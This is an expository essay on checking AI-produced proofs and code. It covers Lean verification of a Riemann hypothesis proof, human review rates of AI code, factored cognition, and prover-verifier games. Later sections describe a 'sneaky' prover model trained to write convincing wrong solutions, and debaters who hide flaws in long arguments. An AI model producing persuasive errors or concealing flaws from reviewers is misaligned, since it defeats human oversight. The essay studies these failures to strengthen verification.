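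Several people independently ran such checks on Alpöge's proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes compiling all 175,187 files, checking each with Lean's kernel, and running nanoda, a checker that other programmers wrote separately. None of these checks found an error. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda took about 28 minutes on a large computer and that another checker, con-leche, took just over three. An older version of con-leche could not check the proof because it did not support one kind of definition the proof uses.

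Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. It passed all six of the kernels that Rubinstein used. Sernau's team also posted a "readable" edition about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest version of a proof is not necessarily the easiest to follow.

### A valid proof of the wrong thing

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not whether that statement means what the author intended. The Lean code below appears to prove that every whole number has a prime factor.

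```lean
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ k, 1 < k → k < n → ¬ k ∣ n

theorem exists_prime_factor (n : Nat) : ∃ p, IsPrime p ∧ p ∣ n :=
  ⟨1, fun _ h1 h2 => absurd h2 (Nat.lt_asymm h1), Nat.one_dvd n⟩
```

The definition calls *n* prime if no number between 1 and *n* divides it, but it should also require *n* to be greater than 1. Without that condition, 1 counts as prime, because there are no numbers between 1 and 1. Since 1 divides everything, the proof in the last line uses 1 as the prime factor every time. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that any number has a prime factor in the usual sense. If the author adds the condition, the proof stops working, and the theorem has to exclude 1, which has no prime factors.

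Some mistakes in a statement are less dangerous because they make it false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, includes a version of Fermat's last theorem that does not exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and the kernel will reject any attempted proof. The mistake in the example about primes is worse because it makes the theorem easier to prove.

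This difference matters for the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math proved in Lean in October 2026. The theorem's statement depends on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification, and describes the existence of a proof as the strongest evidence that the statement was right. A proof is good evidence that the definitions leave no group out, because the theorem would be false if they did. It is much weaker evidence that no definition is too broad, because broader categories make the classification easier to prove.

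People may also misjudge which theorem has been proved. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026. For around 38 of them, the code does not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

### The twenty lines

People have very little to read for the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines of statements for the hypothesis and four related theorems, or 24 with the list of assumptions. The zeta function takes a complex number and returns another. The main statement is that if zeta is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is ½.

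Those few lines rest on definitions in Mathlib, and even experts can make mistakes with these. In Lean, a function must have a value for every input, so Lean defines 1/0 as 0. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Mathlib's version has a value there as a by-product of its construction. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report that their first statement of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude 1. If Mathlib's value at 1 had been zero, the statement would have been trivially false. Other mathematicians noticed the omission, which did no harm because the value is about −0.977.

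A mathematician who reads the name of the zeta function in Lean will think of the function they already know. Treating the name as a single chunk makes the statement short enough to grasp, but the reader has the familiar function in mind rather than Mathlib's definition. A mistake in that definition is easiest to miss where the two differ. The Lean and Mathlib communities had an advantage with the Riemann hypothesis because experts had examined Mathlib's statement of it long before anyone had a proof. But the statements of the four related theorems came with Alpöge's release, and the joint certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis.

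Two proofs can also state a theorem in the same words but rely on different definitions. The long and short proofs use different versions of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland compared the two and found that the top-level definitions were identical but some lower-level ones had changed, and that he had not formally checked that they were equivalent.

Readers also need to know what a proof assumes. Lean lets an author declare an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof, so a dishonest author could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Alpöge's theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, which most of Mathlib also relies on.

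Finally, someone has to make sure that the statement people read is the one the machine checked. The community put the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly, so readers don't have to trust any name inside the 17 million lines. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends this kind of comparison whenever a proof might have been written to mislead, and puts all unreviewed AI-written proofs in that category.

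None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein is using AI models to help write a guide for human readers. The guide's second draft has 265 pages and still depends on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. People can be sure of the result without understanding the argument, but they need to understand the argument to use its ideas elsewhere.

### Software without a theorem

Most programs have no counterpart to those twenty lines. Amazon Web Services comes close with Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, the company proves security properties of a model of Cedar in Lean and tests the production code against that model. But only precise properties can be proved, and many requirements are not precise. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes writing a whole web application in Lean. The programmer counted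 the application as correct if it passed two sets of tests, and proved only a few properties. A program that passes its tests may still do the wrong thing in an untested case.

An AI reviewer has the same difficulty when nobody has written down what the code should do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments on Python functions with one planted bug each. Without a specification, AI reviewers caught from none to all of the bugs, depending on how much specialist knowledge each bug required. One function used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between two known rates. In all five runs, the reviewer raised a different concern and declared the function correct. The code made sense by itself, and only someone who knew which method the business wanted could have seen the mistake.

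People often don't read AI-written code at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found no review for 61% of them. Among those with a review, 59% had only AI reviewers, 31% had both AI and human reviewers, and 10% had only human reviewers, so a person reviewed about 16% of all the changes.

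In projects that had changes from both people and AI agents, the share reviewed by a person was similarly low for AI-written changes (about 30%) and human-written ones (31%). About 26% of people's review comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% on human-written changes. The remaining comments include remarks such as "looks good to me", so the 30% probably overstates how often anyone examined the code.

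*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 developers about how they check AI-written code. Of these, 25% said they read every line before running it, 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it immediately. At least once, 99% had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Developers who read more carefully reported fewer such cases (a correlation of −0.53), though the survey relies on their own accounts.

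Writing code seems to help people check it later. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel (2026) had people complete two programming tasks, one with an AI chatbot and one without, and then look for small errors planted in the results. On average, they found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves, and finished 20% faster. These differences are modest, but understanding was significantly worse among people who relied heavily on the chatbot and put little effort into the task, and their code may need the most checking.

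Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code may not make them inspect it more closely. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 32 software practitioners reviewing Python files. Some sections were labelled as AI-written, although people had written all of the code. Reviewers spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled sections, but their eye movements suggested that they inspected them in no more detail. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not measure whether the extra time helped reviewers find them.

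A label can also sway people for reasons unrelated to the code. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 125 students and professionals to choose between two AI-written fixes for a security flaw, then falsely told them that a person had written one. Most ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human fix.

### Giving each person a small part

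A group can find far more defects than any one of its members. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), 30 people used a language model to help test a program with 38 known defects. Each found an average of 6.5, but together they found 33. Although they were testing code rather than reading it, and the program was not AI-written, the result shows both the promise of sharing the work and a limit. If all the defects had been equally easy to find and people had worked independently, 30 people would almost certainly have found every one. They all missed the same five, so adding more similar people would probably have helped little.

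Those 30 people all worked on the same program. Ought, a nonprofit research lab, studied a more radical division of labour called factored cognition, in which each person sees only a small part of a problem and works on it briefly. If this worked, a group could check something too large for any one member to hold in mind. AI models could eventually replace most of the people.

William Saunders, Ben Rachbach and colleagues at Ought tested the idea in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). They wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Participants caught some false claims by spotting an implausible step. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and the researchers called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. By the same calculation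 Dijkstra made for program components, if people wrongly reject one sound step in ten, they will accept all ten steps of a sound argument only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Better judges would reduce that problem, but they would not help when each part is fine and the parts don't fit together, as with Baum's delocalized defects. Suppose one procedure in a shop's software returns a discount as a fraction, so 20% is 0.2. Another expects a percentage and divides by 100 before applying it. A customer who should pay $80 for a $100 coat will pay $99.80. A reviewer who sees only one of the two procedures will find nothing wrong with it.

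One remedy is to assign people to check pairs of parts as well. Ten parts have 45 pairs, and 100 parts have 4,950. Some errors appear only when three parts interact, and 100 parts have 161,700 groups of three. The parts in most of these groups have nothing to do with each other, but someone has to know the whole program well enough to say which groups matter, and dividing the work was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

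A better remedy is to state exactly what each part requires and guarantees. If the first procedure's description is "returns a fraction between 0 and 1" and the second's is "expects a percentage between 0 and 100", a reviewer can see the mismatch without reading either procedure. In the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, every intermediate result has an exact statement, and the kernel rejects any step that uses a result in a way its statement does not allow. The proof is in effect a task divided into more than a million parts, which fit together because a machine checks every connection between them. Film reviews and most software don't have such exact specifications.

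Dividing an argument into steps also helps a dishonest author hide a flaw. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020, after experiments in which people debated questions in front of a judge. A debater could build a large argument knowing that it had a flaw somewhere, but not where. Because each step looked plausible, checking one step at a time did not help the judge, and an honest opponent could be confident that the conclusion was wrong but unable to point to the bad step.

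### Training a model to be checkable

A developer can also train the model to write solutions that are easier to check, instead of dividing a long solution among many readers. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions became harder to follow, and people with little time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them as before the training, which suggests that training for legibility may be needed.

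The researchers then set up a game between a strong model, called the prover, and a much smaller one, called the verifier. The prover plays two roles. In both, it earns a reward for solutions that the verifier rates as convincing, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution to tell right from wrong, and the game repeats. A confident tone alone won't earn the helpful prover a reward, because the sneaky prover will have used it too and the verifier will have learned to discount it.

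Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although no people took part in the training. The small model was therefore a useful stand-in for a hurried reader. However, the model trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained only to be correct, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax. Grade-school problems are easy for the models of late 2026, so the size of this loss may be quite different now.

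People also got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. The game trains a model to write both clear right answers and persuasive wrong ones, so a developer has to be sure which kind a reader is getting. Training the verifier also requires problems with known answers, which are missing for the tasks where people most need help with checking.

A solution can also be wrong even when every step is clear. Suppose a shop sells 12 pens in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, and the question is how many it sells that day. A solution that says "half of 12 is 6, so the answer is 6" has correct arithmetic but gives only the afternoon's sales. Readers can catch this error in a two-line solution because they can see the question and the answer together, but by the end of a 500-line solution they might have forgotten the exact question, even if each line is clearly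 written.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, proposes using two models to avoid the legibility tax. One is trained only to be correct. The other, a translator, learns to rewrite the first model's solutions so that a weaker checker can follow them, without changing the answer. The rewritten solution may differ greatly from how the first model found the answer. This is harmless for a mathematics problem, because a sound argument establishes the answer however it was found. With software, a clear explanation helps only if it matches the program that runs, and someone still has to check that it does.
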